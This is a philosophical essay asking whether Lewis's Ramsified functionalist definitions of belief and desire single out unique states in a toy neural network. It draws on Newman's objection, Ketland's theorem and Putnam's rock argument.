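# Can role-based definitions of belief and desire pick out unique states in a neural network?

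## Defining belief and desire by their roles in a neural network

Functionalism is the view that a state is a belief, a desire or a pain because of the role it plays in the system that has it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), a mental state's causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour determine its type. On a deliberately crude version, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to cause anxiety, wincing and a desire to be out of that state. Neither this account of pain nor the corresponding account of belief requires a brain or nerve tissue. An artificial neural network is a program in which simple units pass numbers to one another along connections whose strengths are adjusted during training. A functionalist can therefore ask whether such a network has states with the right causes and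 effects to be beliefs and desires, and if so, which states they are.

A description of the roles of belief and desire may fit more than one set of a network's inner states. Some of these sets may be gerrymandered, meaning that they are arbitrary groupings whose only merit is that they fit. If many sets fit, the description does not settle which state is the network's belief that it will rain. How serious this problem is depends on exactly what the definition contains, so it helps to write one out in full.

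### Why belief and desire need defining together

Logical behaviourists, the functionalists' predecessors, held that a statement about someone's mind means the same as a statement about how that person is disposed to behave. Believing that it will rain might then be a disposition to take an umbrella when leaving the house. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach objected in 1957 that such translations fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection with Gene, who believes that it is going to rain but leaves his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. His belief would lead him to take the umbrella only if he also wanted to stay dry, which he doesn't.

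What a desire leads someone to do also depends on their beliefs. As McGinn points out in *Belief, Desire, and Action*, a desire to stay dry will not lead anyone to take an umbrella unless they also believe that umbrellas keep people dry. Attempts to define desire by itself run into the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) starts with a simple proposal that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. By that definition, a woman who tends to stutter would count as desiring to stutter. The common repair is to say that someone who desires a thing is disposed to take whatever actions they believe are likely to bring it about, which makes the definition of desire depend on belief.

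A definition of belief has to mention desire, and vice versa, so defining them one at a time is circular. *What Is Functionalism?* (Block, 2007) quotes David Armstrong, who did not consider this circle vicious. He took it to show that the two concepts "must be introduced together or not at all". The definitions must therefore introduce both concepts together without using either word.

### A network that takes an umbrella

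A very small network can show how this works. It has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, so four situations are possible. The first input is 1 when there are clouds, and the second is 1 when staying dry earns a reward. Two hidden units sit between the inputs and the output, with h₁ copying the clouds input and h₂ copying the reward input. The output unit adds the two hidden values, and the network takes an umbrella if the sum is greater than 1.5.

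| Clouds | Dryness rewarded | h₁ | h₂ | Takes umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

A miniature psychology for this network has four clauses:

1. Clouds cause the belief that it will rain.
2. The reward setting produces the desire to stay dry.
3. The belief and the desire together cause taking the umbrella.
4. Neither of them alone causes it.

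The toy case of two copied bits is useful because one can list everything that happens in it. Nobody need think that the bits amount to a mind. Block similarly uses a drinks machine, in which one internal state stands in for a "$1-desire", and remarks that no functionalist would credit a Coke machine with desires. Functionalists make the analogous claim about a far more complicated system.

### From a theory to its Ramsey sentence

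The basic device comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. In an example from *Theories* (Ramsey 1929), a person sees blue, red or nothing, feels their eyes open and shut, and steps forwards and backwards. The person explains these experiences with a theory that there are three places, each blue or red at any given time, and that the person is always at one of them. Ramsey asked whether one could define the added items, such as the colour of a place at a time, explicitly in terms of the experiences. He found that one could, but only by complicated and arbitrary definitions. For instance, the theory contains no law for the colour of the third place, so one could stipulate that it is red whenever nobody observes it to be blue, or equally well that it is blue whenever nobody observes it to be red.

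He concluded that such definitions are unnecessary, and that the best way to write the theory is to begin "there are things such that" and then state everything about them within the scope of that opening. He compared the result to a story that begins "Once upon a time", whose later sentences have no complete meaning outside the story. He did not mind that several different assignments might make the story true, since he thought that any useful theory has more degrees of freedom than the facts it explains.

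David Lewis turned the device into a method of definition, first in general form in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) and then for the mind in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972). The later paper opens with a detective reconstructing a murder in a country house. The detective tells a story about three conspirators, X, Y and Z, without explaining who they are, so the listeners understand the names only as standing for whoever did the things in the story. If the listeners then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did those things and that no other three people did, they must conclude that X, Y and Z are Plum, Peacock and Mustard. Lewis proposed that words like "belief" and "desire" work the same way, with common-sense psychology as the story.

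To apply the method, one first writes the theory as a single sentence in which the mental terms are names of states. For common-sense psychology the raw material is the set of platitudes about the mind that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. For the umbrella network it is the four clauses. Let B name the belief that it will rain and D the desire to stay dry. The theory, or "postulate" in Lewis's terminology, is then:

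T(B, D) is the condition that clouds cause B, the reward setting causes D, and B and D together cause taking the umbrella, but neither causes it without the other.

Treating "the belief that it will rain" as one named state is a simplification. People can believe indefinitely many things, and Lewis preferred to speak of a single state of belief that relates people to propositions, much as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers. This refinement is unnecessary for a network with one belief and one desire.

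The next step is to mark the old terms, which are all those we understood before the theory was introduced. Lewis calls them O-terms and warns that the O does not stand for "observational". Here they are the words for clouds, the reward setting and taking the umbrella, together with "causes" and the logical words, which leaves B and D as the only new terms.

Role-based definitions rely on the old vocabulary to tell belief and desire apart. In the umbrella network, the two hidden units have exactly the same effect on the output, so only their links to inputs we can already describe distinguish them. Without the clauses about clouds and the reward setting, h₁ could just as well be the desire and h₂ the belief. The old terms must also keep their ordinary meanings when applied to inner states. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* discusses John Winnie's proof that no scientific theory has a unique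 realization. Lewis accepts that the proof is sound but replies that most of Winnie's alternative realizations depend on reinterpreting some old term as it applies to theoretical entities. If "causes" could mean anything when applied to hidden units, the definitions could not pick out unique states.

One then replaces each new term with a variable:

T(x, y) is the claim that clouds cause x, the reward setting causes y, and x and y together cause taking the umbrella, but neither causes it without the other.

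The formula now contains no mental words. Any pair of states that makes it true is a realization of the theory, and each state in the pair is a realizer. According to the table, the pair "h₁ is at 1, h₂ is at 1" is a realization. Clouds put h₁ at 1 whatever the reward setting, and the reward setting puts h₂ at 1 with or without clouds. When both units are at 1, their sum is 2, which is over the threshold. When only one is at 1, the sum is too low.

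Putting existential quantifiers in front gives the Ramsey sentence of the theory:

∃x ∃y (clouds cause x & the reward setting causes y & x and y together cause taking the umbrella & x without y does not cause it & y without x does not cause it)

In words, there are two states that stand in these relations to clouds, to the reward setting, to umbrella-taking and to each other. For a theory with n new terms, the general form is ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T(x₁, …, xₙ). The original theory and its Ramsey sentence have the same consequences that can be stated in the old vocabulary alone, so we can use either one to predict when the network takes the umbrella.

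Common-sense psychology will be wrong in places, and Lewis allows for this. He suggests replacing the conjunction of all the platitudes with a disjunction of all the conjunctions of most of them, so the theory can still be true if a few platitudes are false. But whatever satisfies all of the platitudes also satisfies most of them, so the looser theory has at least as many realizations as the strict one and may well have more.

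### The clause for exactly one realization

A Ramsey sentence is true if at least one set of states fits. This was enough for Ramsey's purposes. It is too little for a definition, because "the belief that it will rain" purports to name one thing. Lewis therefore adds that exactly one pair fits:

∃v ∃w ∀x ∀y (T(x, y) ↔ (x = v & y = w))

There are states v and w such that a pair realizes the theory if and only if it is the pair of v and w. The definitions follow directly:

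B = the v such that ∃w ∀x ∀y (T(x, y) ↔ (x = v & y = w))

D = the w such that ∃v ∀x ∀y (T(x, y) ↔ (x = v & y = w))

These are Ramsified definitions. The belief is the first member of the only pair of states that fits the roles, and the desire is the second. Neither is defined using mental words, so the definitions are no longer circular. If no pair fits, neither term names anything, and Lewis holds that the same is true if several pairs fit.

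The clause requires that exactly one pair of states satisfy the theory. Lewis notes that requiring uniqueness of the members one at a time would not be enough. Suppose one state fits with exactly one partner and another fits with either of two. Then exactly one state has exactly one partner, but three different pairs satisfy the theory.

The Ramsey sentence does not imply that the theory has only one realization in the network. Lewis held that anyone who puts forward a theory as introducing new names implicitly asserts that it has only one. Suppose someone inspects the umbrella network and establishes that the pair "h₁ is at 1, h₂ is at 1" fits. Lewis calls such a finding a weak reduction premise. Together with the theory and the definitions, it logically implies that the belief is the state of h₁ being at 1. The identification therefore depends partly on the theory, which on Lewis's reading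 already includes the claim that nothing else fits. An investigator who does not want to assume that claim needs what Lewis calls a strong reduction premise, that this pair fits and no other pair does. That premise and the definitions imply the identification without assuming the theory.

The clause requires uniqueness only within each individual. Functionalists generally accept that different physical states can play the same role in different creatures, and Lewis agreed that the realizers might vary between species or even between people. He thought it reasonable to hope that a good theory is in fact realized in only one way, but did not claim that it could be realized in only one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says that functionalists require the definitions to be uniquely satisfied "for each individual". A counterexample would therefore need a second pair of states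 within the same umbrella network, not a second network with its hidden units wired in the opposite order.

One might hope to avoid the problem by leaving the clause out, and some standard formulations do. Block defines being in pain as being in some state or other that occupies the pain position in a realization of the theory. Carried over to the umbrella network, this gives:

The network believes that it will rain if and only if ∃x ∃y (T(x, y) & the network is in x)

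Philosophers call this role functionalism, since it identifies the belief with the property of having some state that plays the role. Realizer functionalism identifies the belief with the particular state that plays the role. A role functionalist doesn't need exactly one state to play the role, but someone who wants to find the belief in the network and perhaps alter it is looking for a realizer. Role functionalism still has a problem if many pairs fit, because the network then has the belief whenever it is in the first member of any of them, and some of those first members may occur when there are no clouds.

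### What a trained network offers as candidates

The variables x and y range over states, and the only states considered so far have been single hidden units at particular values. In a network with thousands of units, an investigator might mean several other things by a state.

Each unit in a layer of the network produces a number for each input. The list of these numbers is the layer's activation, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The umbrella network's hidden layer has two units, so its activations are points in a plane, and only four occur: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A whole activation is usually too specific to be a belief. The belief that it will rain should be present whenever there are clouds, which covers both (1, 0) and (1, 1), so its realizer has to be something the two points have in common, not either point itself.

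In this network, they share the value of a single unit. This is rare in larger networks, where one unit may respond to several unrelated features of the input and one feature may slightly affect many units. Researchers therefore often look at directions in activation space. A direction is a list of weights, one for each unit, and the position of an activation along it is the weighted sum w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. To define a state that is either present or absent, researchers set a threshold and count the state as present when the sum exceeds it.

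Researchers usually find such directions with a probe, a function fitted to predict a chosen variable from a network's activations. They run the network on many inputs, label each one (clouds or no clouds, say), and adjust the function until it recovers the labels from the activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum with a threshold, so it divides the activation space in two with a flat boundary. More flexible probes can pick out curved or scattered regions. With either kind, the network is in the candidate state when its activation falls in the region the probe marks off. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the variable, but does not by itself show that the rest of the network uses that information.

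These candidates multiply quickly even in the umbrella network. One state is present when h₁ is greater than 0.5, and another when h₁ + 0.2h₂ is greater than 0.5. At the four activations the network reaches, the weighted sums are 0, 1, 0.2 and 1.2, so both states are present when there are clouds and absent when there are none. They can differ at other activations. If an experimenter forced the hidden units to 0.4 and 0.9, the weighted sum would be 0.58 and only the second state would be present. The two count as one state if a state is just the set of ordinary situations in which it obtains, and as two if a state is a region of activation space. Lewis's uniqueness clause contains the expression x = v, so it has no definite truth value until someone chooses between these ways of counting states, and the logic does not determine that choice.

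This raises some doubt about one of Lewis's own examples. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* considers a machine that we first understand only through laws of the form "in this state, this input leads to that state and that output", and later through a complete account of its internal workings. Lewis thought we could reasonably expect the complete account to rule out a second realization of the laws, because the only states responsible for outputs in ordinary machines are ones we can describe in terms of currents, voltages, and the positions and momenta of moving parts.

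A neural network comes as close to this case as anything could, because an investigator with access to it can read every connection strength and activation and so has a complete account of its workings. The vocabulary of activations can also describe any region of the space, however oddly shaped. Because the account is complete, the true realizers, if there are any, must be among the describable states. But Lewis needed all the other describable states to violate the four clauses, and completeness does not guarantee this.

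### Satisfied too easily, or satisfied more than once

One complaint about a Ramsified definition is that too many systems satisfy it. The umbrella network satisfies the four-clause theory, but few people would conclude that it believes anything. Block regards this as functionalism's major weakness, because a functionalist definition of pain ties it to the world only through inputs and outputs, and it seems conceivable that something could meet that definition without being in pain. He has also worried that a sufficiently loose theory might be true of the economy of Bolivia.

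The other complaint is that the states of a single network might satisfy the definition in more than one way. This complaint could fail even if the charge about Bolivia is right, since a mindless system might contain exactly one pair of states that fits the definition. It could also hold for a system that clearly has beliefs, such as a human being, if several sets of its states fit equally well.

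A longer and more demanding theory should help with both problems. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* points out that strengthening a theory lowers the risk that several things realize it and raises the risk that nothing does. This may mostly answer the complaint about Bolivia, since we can keep adding platitudes about perception, inference and planning until economies and drinks machines no longer satisfy the theory. It is less clear how much this helps with uniqueness. Each added platitude brings in more states for the variables to range over. If the old vocabulary only weakly limits what counts as a state or a cause, someone constructing a rival realization can adjust the new states along with the old ones.

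## How many assignments fit when only structure is specified

We can construct a rival realization from an existing one. We pair each thing in the domain (the collection of things the theory is about) with a thing in the same domain, so that no two have the same partner. We then redefine every property and relation in the theory so that it holds of the partners instead of the originals.

The domain is the four joint states of the umbrella network's hidden layer, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). On the assignment used so far, the belief is present in (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the desire in (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping (0, 0) with (1, 1) gives a redefined belief, belief*, which is present in (1, 0) and (0, 0), and a redefined desire, desire*, which is present in (0, 1) and (0, 0).

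The pattern is the same as before. Belief* and desire* each occur in two joint states, one joint state has both, and one has neither. In general, if π is a one-to-one reshuffling of the domain and R is a relation on it, the redefined relation is:

R* = {(π(a), π(b)) : (a, b) is in R}

R* holds between the partners of two things exactly when R holds between the two things. So anything true of R that can be stated in logical vocabulary alone is also true of R*.

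Statements about behaviour rule out more assignments. The network takes an umbrella only in (1, 1), where belief* and desire* are both absent. The statement that it takes one exactly when both are present would be true only if we also redefined "taking an umbrella" so that the network counts as taking one in (0, 0). Anyone watching the network would reject that redefinition. The number of rival assignments therefore depends on which words must keep their ordinary meanings.

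### Newman's argument against Russell

Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, considered the extreme case in which only the words of logic keep their meanings. He was criticizing Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). Russell held that we know the qualities of our own perceptions but can infer only the structure of the unperceived world.

Two systems have the same structure, in the sense Newman took over from Russell, if their members can be paired one to one so that members of one are related exactly when their partners in the other are. Newman's example is a group of people represented by dots, with a line joining two dots if the people they represent know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group, even though being joined by a line is a different relation from knowing someone.

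Now suppose someone produces such a drawing and claims that the people in the next room have this structure under some relation. If there are as many people as dots, the claim cannot be false. One can pair the people with the dots in any order and let the relation hold between two people whenever a line joins their dots. Newman's general point is that any collection with the right number of things has any given structure under some relation. If we knew only the structure of the unperceived world, we could discover only how many things it contains. Newman thought this was clearly too little. He thought that whether matter consists of atoms, for instance, was a real question for evidence to settle.

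One could reply that relations made up in this way aren't real. Newman defined a fictitious relation as one whose only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, so that one can specify it only by listing the pairs. He gave the example of four objects, a, α, β and γ, and a relation that holds only between a and each of the other three. This relation seems fictitious, but the real relation of being denoted by letters of different alphabets holds between the same pairs. Once the objects have names, one can find a real relation in this way for any structure. The defender of structure would have to exclude such relations as trivial and keep only the important ones. But Russell's position gives us no way to judge importance, because we are supposed to know only which things these relations connect.

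Newman's discussion of causation matters most for belief and desire. He took the relation that structures Russell's world to be "causal continuity", which holds between events that are causally next to each other. He argued that if we know only the structure of this relation, calling it causal does not help, because "causal" is then just a label for whichever relation has that structure. If we do know what it is for one event to be causally next to another, we know something about the unperceived world that is not structural. Newman concluded that anyone who claims to know more about that world than how many things it contains has to admit some such direct understanding. His argument therefore applies to theories that leave every relation open, but not to a theory that includes a causal relation we already understand.

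Russell answered Newman in a letter of 24 April 1928. How he took the objection is open to dispute, because Landini (2018) argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that the text of the letter is missing a crucial "not".

### From Russell to Ramsey sentences

A Ramsey sentence usually keeps some ordinary vocabulary, so it isn't obvious that Newman's argument applies to it. In the earlier definitions of belief and desire, the variables stood for states. Philosophers of science more often replace predicates, the words for properties and relations, and the argument is a problem for Ramsey sentences of this kind. Jeffrey Ketland's *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II* (2009) uses the example "Max Born is the grandfather of Olivia Newton-John." Replacing "is the grandfather of" with a variable gives "There is some relation that Max Born bears to Olivia Newton-John." The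 new sentence would be true of any two people, whether or not one was the other's grandfather.

William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman argued in 1985 that leaving the observational words in place does not help much. They held that if a theory is consistent, all its purely observational consequences are true, and the domain contains enough things, then its Ramsey sentence is true as a matter of set theory or second-order logic (logic that allows "there is a relation such that ..."). On this reading, physics would be true whenever its observational predictions were true, regardless of how atoms and fields behaved.

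In *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, Demopoulos and Friedman stress that Newman's problem arises after everyone has agreed which things the theory describes, when one must still choose between different relations on those things. Russell knew that the axioms of geometry are true of sets of numbers as well as of points in physical space, but he could rule the numbers out because they have no connection with what we observe. Similarly, someone who has read out every activation in a network has settled which states there are, but must still choose between different relations on them.

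Ketland set out to state the claim precisely and prove it. The earlier of his two papers, *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* (2004), divides the world into observable and theoretical things and sorts predicates accordingly. Observational predicates apply only to observable things, theoretical predicates apply only to theoretical things, and mixed predicates relate one kind to the other. The Ramsey sentence replaces the theoretical and mixed predicates with variables that can stand for any relation whatsoever, however arbitrary. Ketland proved that this Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model, meaning a structure in which everything in the theory holds, that meets two conditions:

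1. **Empirical correctness.** One can pair the observable things in the model with the real ones so that all the observational relations match.
2. **Cardinality.** The model has exactly as many theoretical things as the world does.

One half of the proof assumes that the Ramsey sentence is true. Some relations then make it true, and the world together with those relations is a model that meets both conditions.

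The other half uses the construction from the start of this section, which the umbrella network can illustrate. Suppose someone who has never looked inside the network makes up a story about it. The story includes four situations, with the right behaviour in each, and four imaginary inner states called "neither", "belief only", "desire only" and "both". Each situation leads to one of these states. Clouds and a reward lead to "both", which is the only state that leads to taking an umbrella. The story is empirically correct because its situations and behaviour match the real ones. It also has the right number of inner states, since the network has four joint hidden states.

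We can pair the imaginary states with the hidden states in any order, for example with "both" paired with (0, 0). We then define a new relation, leading*, which holds between real things whenever leading holds between their partners in the story. Clouds and a reward lead* to (0, 0), and (0, 0) leads* to taking an umbrella. In reality, clouds and a reward lead to (1, 1), and (0, 0) leads to leaving the umbrella at home. But the Ramsey sentence requires only that some relation have the right pattern, and leading* does. Ketland concludes that if a theory's structural content is whatever its Ramsey sentence adds to empirical correctness, then that content is only a condition on the number of theoretical things.

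The theorem also shows that, contrary to Demopoulos and Friedman, true observational consequences are not always enough. A theory can have only true observational consequences and still have no empirically correct model. Ketland (2009) mentions an example due to Johan van Benthem. It starts with the ordinary theory of the ordering of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and adds that something has property T, that 0 lacks it, and that whenever a number lacks it, the next number does too. Every consequence about the ordering alone is true. But no property of these numbers could be T, because if 0 lacks it then 1 does, and so on, which leaves no number that has it. Ketland shows that gaps like this arise only in infinite domains. A network running on a digital computer has finitely many states, so the correction makes no practical difference to it.

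Philosophers have disputed how much the result shows. According to *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), the result's exact form depends on how one separates the observable from the theoretical, but the variants are much the same. Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, denies that a Ramsey sentence reduces to a trivial statement about the size of the domain, and attributes that view to ignoring the central role of observation in science. Zahar is right that a Ramsey sentence has more content than a claim about size, and Ketland's first condition supplies that additional content. But the condition doesn't help find a belief inside a network, because it concerns only what one can observe from outside.

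### Does functionalism collapse into behaviourism?

Ketland's theorem seems to apply directly to psychology. Stimuli and behaviour can be treated as the observable things, mental states as the theoretical things, and the causal links between the two as mixed relations. The Ramsey sentence of common-sense psychology is then true of someone if and only if the theory has a model that matches their stimuli and behaviour and contains the right number of mental states. Functionalism would then amount to behaviourism plus a count of mental states. Few functionalists could accept this, since much of the case for their view rests on the failings of behaviourism.

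The argument depends on replacing the causal links with variables, but Lewis keeps them because he counts causal words as part of the old vocabulary. Cei and French (2006) point out in *Looking for structure in all the wrong places* that Lewis rejected the division into observational and theoretical terms altogether, so his Ramsey sentences are still full of theoretical content. A rival assignment therefore cannot rely on the relation of leading*, because (0, 0) does not cause the network to take an umbrella.

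Ketland knew that this choice matters. He had found no explicit discussion of what to do with mixed predicates, and replaced them with variables "pending further clarification". Pierre Cruse later objected that they should count as observational and stay in place. Ketland showed in 2009 that if they do, the truth of the Ramsey sentence depends partly on facts about unobservable things, and only the claims about relations purely among unobservable things reduce to claims about how many such things there are, though he thought that this achieves little.

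It achieves more in psychology, where mental states are connected to each other by largely the same relation that connects them to the world. Ketland uses the example of "part of". My thumb is part of my hand, blood cells are parts of my thumb, and molecules are parts of blood cells. If observational predicates apply only to observable things, "part of" has to be split into three separate relations, which Ketland calls artificial. It would be equally artificial to split "causes" into one relation between clouds and beliefs and another between beliefs and intentions, and then claim that we understand only the first. If there is just one relation and we understand it, the theorem has nothing left to trivialize.

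The word "causes" applies to mental states as well as physical ones. The split therefore can't be defended by saying that physical predicates do not apply to mental states, though that may be a good reason to keep colour words out of psychology. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis requires the intended interpretation of a theory's new terms to extend the existing interpretation of the old language, so the old words keep their interpretation. (Hilary Putnam's permutation argument about reference allows the old words to be reinterpreted too.) This leaves open how many rival assignments a fixed relation of causation excludes.

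The uniqueness clause is another problem for the charge that functionalism is behaviourism. Ketland's theorem is about the plain Ramsey sentence, and he notes that Lewis's version is stronger because it requires exactly one realization. Reshuffling makes the plain sentence easy to satisfy but Lewis's harder, since every rival realization violates uniqueness. If "causes" could be reinterpreted freely, "belief" and "desire" would usually name nothing, which would be a serious problem for functionalism but would not make it behaviourism.

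Someone might try to extend the collapse to Lewis's sentence by induction. The induction would start with a theory that has one stimulus, one mental state and one piece of behaviour, such as that a pinprick causes pain and pain causes a cry of "ouch". A theory of reflexes might have the same modified Ramsey sentence, so the sentence apparently specifies only the stimulus, the behaviour and the number of states between them. Adding another stimulus, response or mental state never seems to change this, since one can always think of further relations that fit the pattern.

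This argument falls short of a strict proof because each step from one theory to the next relies on the unproved claim that alternative relations will always be available. If "causes" keeps its meaning, many of those relations are unavailable. The argument also has a gap at the start, because a theory of pain and a theory of reflexes can share a form even if no one person contains two states that satisfy it. If one person does contain two, the uniqueness clause is false of that person, so it cannot be a trivial truth about their behaviour.

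### Counting the codings of the umbrella network

The charge of behaviourism thus fails against Lewis's definitions as he wrote them. It is still useful to ask how far behaviour alone narrows down the inner states, and the umbrella network is small enough for us to count the possibilities. A coding assigns the labels "neither", "belief only", "desire only" and "both" to the network's four joint hidden states, using each label once, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 codings.

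We now require the network to take an umbrella exactly when the belief and the desire are both present. It takes one only in state (1, 1), so that state must be labelled "both". The other three labels can go on the other three states in any order, so 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 codings remain.

| Coding | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Belief present when | Desire present when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | neither | belief only | desire only | h₁ = 1 | h₂ = 1 |
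| 2 | neither | desire only | belief only | h₂ = 1 | h₁ = 1 |
| 3 | belief only | neither | desire only | h₁ = h₂ | h₂ = 1 |
| 4 | desire only | neither | belief only | h₂ = 1 | h₁ = h₂ |
| 5 | belief only | desire only | neither | h₁ = h₂ | h₁ = 1 |
| 6 | desire only | belief only | neither | h₁ = 1 | h₁ = h₂ |

The first coding is the intended one, and the second swaps the two roles. The other four use the less natural-looking property of the two hidden units having the same value. In coding 3, for instance, the network counts as believing that it will rain when there are both clouds and a reward, or neither. But the umbrella comes out exactly when this "belief" and the desire are both present, as the theory requires.

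The six codings are also a problem for role functionalism, which requires only that some state or other occupy the belief role. Each of the four joint states includes the belief under at least one surviving coding. So if behaviour were the only constraint, the network would always believe that it will rain, whether or not there were clouds.

The four-clause theory mentions clouds and the reward setting as well as behaviour. Requiring the belief to be present exactly when there are clouds leaves only codings 1 and 6. Also requiring the desire to be present exactly when dryness earns a reward leaves only coding 1. The toy network makes this easy because each mental state has its own input and copies it perfectly. Common-sense psychology seldom ties a belief to a single kind of situation. People can expect rain because they heard a forecast, and they can fail to notice the clouds.

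Larger systems have far more codings. With n mental states, each either present or absent, there are 2ⁿ combinations and (2ⁿ)! ways of assigning them to the same number of joint states. (The exclamation mark stands for a factorial, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to the one given.) If the system acts in a special way only when all n states are present, (2ⁿ − 1)! codings remain. That leaves 5,040 of 40,320 codings for three mental states, and about 1.3 × 10¹² of 2.1 × 10¹³ for four. As n grows, the behavioural requirement excludes a larger share of the codings, but the number remaining still rises very quickly.

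A wider range of behaviour would further reduce the number of codings that fit. Suppose the theory divides the combinations into groups by the behaviour each should produce, and the network's joint states divide into groups of the same sizes. A coding fits if it matches each group of combinations to the corresponding group of joint states, so the number that fit is the product of the factorials of the group sizes. In the umbrella network, one group has three members and the other has one, so 3! × 1! = 6 codings fit. If every combination led to a different behaviour, each group would have one member and only one coding would fit.

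In these figures, states that occur in the same ordinary situations count as one state. If states are instead regions of activation space, each coding corresponds to an unlimited number of pairs of regions.

### Reordering units together with their weights

Neural networks also have a well-known symmetry that is easy to confuse with these codings. If the units in a hidden layer are reordered and each keeps its incoming and outgoing connections, the network's output stays the same for every input, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. A layer of 16 units therefore has 16! equivalent orderings, or about 2.1 × 10¹³.

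Reordering the hidden units does not give a network a second belief. In the umbrella network, it would make the first hidden unit copy the reward input and the second copy the clouds input, so clouds without a reward would produce the activation (0, 1) instead of (1, 0). The belief would move to the second unit along with the connections that make it a belief. "The state that clouds cause" would pick out only the first unit before the change and only the second after it. Coding 2 in the table also puts the belief in the second unit, but it leaves the connections where they were, so the reward setting produces the "belief" and clouds produce the "desire".

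The number of orderings can therefore differ widely from the number of codings. The umbrella network has two hidden units and only two orderings, but 24 codings. A network with 16 hidden units might have exactly one state that plays the belief role in each of its 2.1 × 10¹³ orderings. The exception is when two units have identical incoming and outgoing connections. Swapping them leaves the network unchanged, so the other unit also plays any role that one plays.

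## Requiring real causes and counterfactuals

If "causes" keeps its ordinary meaning, the clause that clouds cause the belief covers more than the days on which someone watched the network. Suppose that for a month dryness earns a reward on every cloudy day and on no clear day. The umbrella network's two hidden units then have the same value every day, and h₂ is 1 exactly when there are clouds. The month's record therefore fits an assignment in which the belief that it will rain is h₂ being 1. But the clouds did not cause h₂ to be 1, because on a cloudy day without a reward it would have stayed at 0.

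A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in other circumstances. If too many sets of states fit a definition, the obvious first repair is to hold the meaning of "causes" fixed and require the states to satisfy the right counterfactuals as well as match the record of what actually happened. Much of what we know about how far this helps comes from a debate over what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

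### Putnam's rock

A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and, if the machine takes inputs, each input. A physical object implements the automaton if one can match its physical states to the machine's states so that the physical states follow one another as the table requires. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam claimed to prove that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton without inputs and outputs. David Chalmers goes through the proof and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

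Putnam's example is an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. We watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and divide the time into seven one-minute intervals. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from some natural clock constantly affect it. Let s₁ be the group of all total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the group for the next minute, and so on up to s₇. No total state belongs to two groups. Now define two new physical states:

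a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇

b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

The rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a. If we match a with A and b with B, this is the same sequence the automaton goes through. To match a different automaton, we only need to join the seven groups differently. States formed by joining others with "or" are called disjunctions, and Putnam's proof depends on allowing any disjunction to count as a state.

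John Searle made a similar claim with less argument. According to Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Searle held that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. On his view, a big enough wall would run any program. Jack Copeland later proved a version of this claim. In his proof, the labels for a computer's storage slots can move from one part of the object to another over time.

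Putnam and Searle argued that if running the right program were enough for having a mind, rocks and walls would have minds. The same method works inside things that do have minds. One could sort a person's total states minute by minute and join them into a second "belief" and a second "desire" that follow one another just as the real ones do. Lewis's uniqueness clause would then be false of that person.

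Putnam accepted that one can't relabel inputs and outputs as freely as inner states. For automata with inputs and outputs, he claimed only that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. He concluded that functionalism, if correct, would imply behaviourism. Ketland's theorem seemed to support the same charge, but Putnam's argument for it doesn't replace the word "causes" with a variable.

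### What the counterfactuals exclude

Chalmers argues that the rock does not have the right causal structure. It went from a to b at 12:01, but only because of the conditions around it that day. A slightly warmer breeze might have put it in a total state that belongs to neither a nor b. Putnam had argued that the rock's state in one minute, together with the conditions at its boundary, determines its state in the next. Chalmers points out that the next state also depends on the boundary conditions during the next minute, which Putnam is not entitled to include.

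An automaton's table also usually contains transitions that a particular run never uses. For example, the table might include a transition from state C to state D even though the run never enters C. An object that implements the automaton would still have gone into D if it had been in C. Putnam's construction reproduces only the one run, so it doesn't match any physical state with C.

Putnam anticipated an objection about counterfactuals and answered that counterfactuals depend on a vague notion of similarity between possible worlds. Chalmers replies that he requires the system to go from state a to state b whenever it is in a, however it got there, much as the law of gravity holds whatever the circumstances. He says this requirement doesn't involve comparing possible worlds for similarity.

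These requirements exclude Putnam's rock as he described it, but Chalmers shows that they are still easy to satisfy. Suppose the rock contains a clock, a part that goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays at whatever setting someone gives it. We match the clock's successive states with the states the automaton would go through from its starting point, as Putnam did. If some of the automaton's states never come up, we pick one of them, match it with the start of the clock's sequence at another dial setting, and carry on from there. Every counterfactual in the table is now true, so anything with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because they can do only one thing from any given state.

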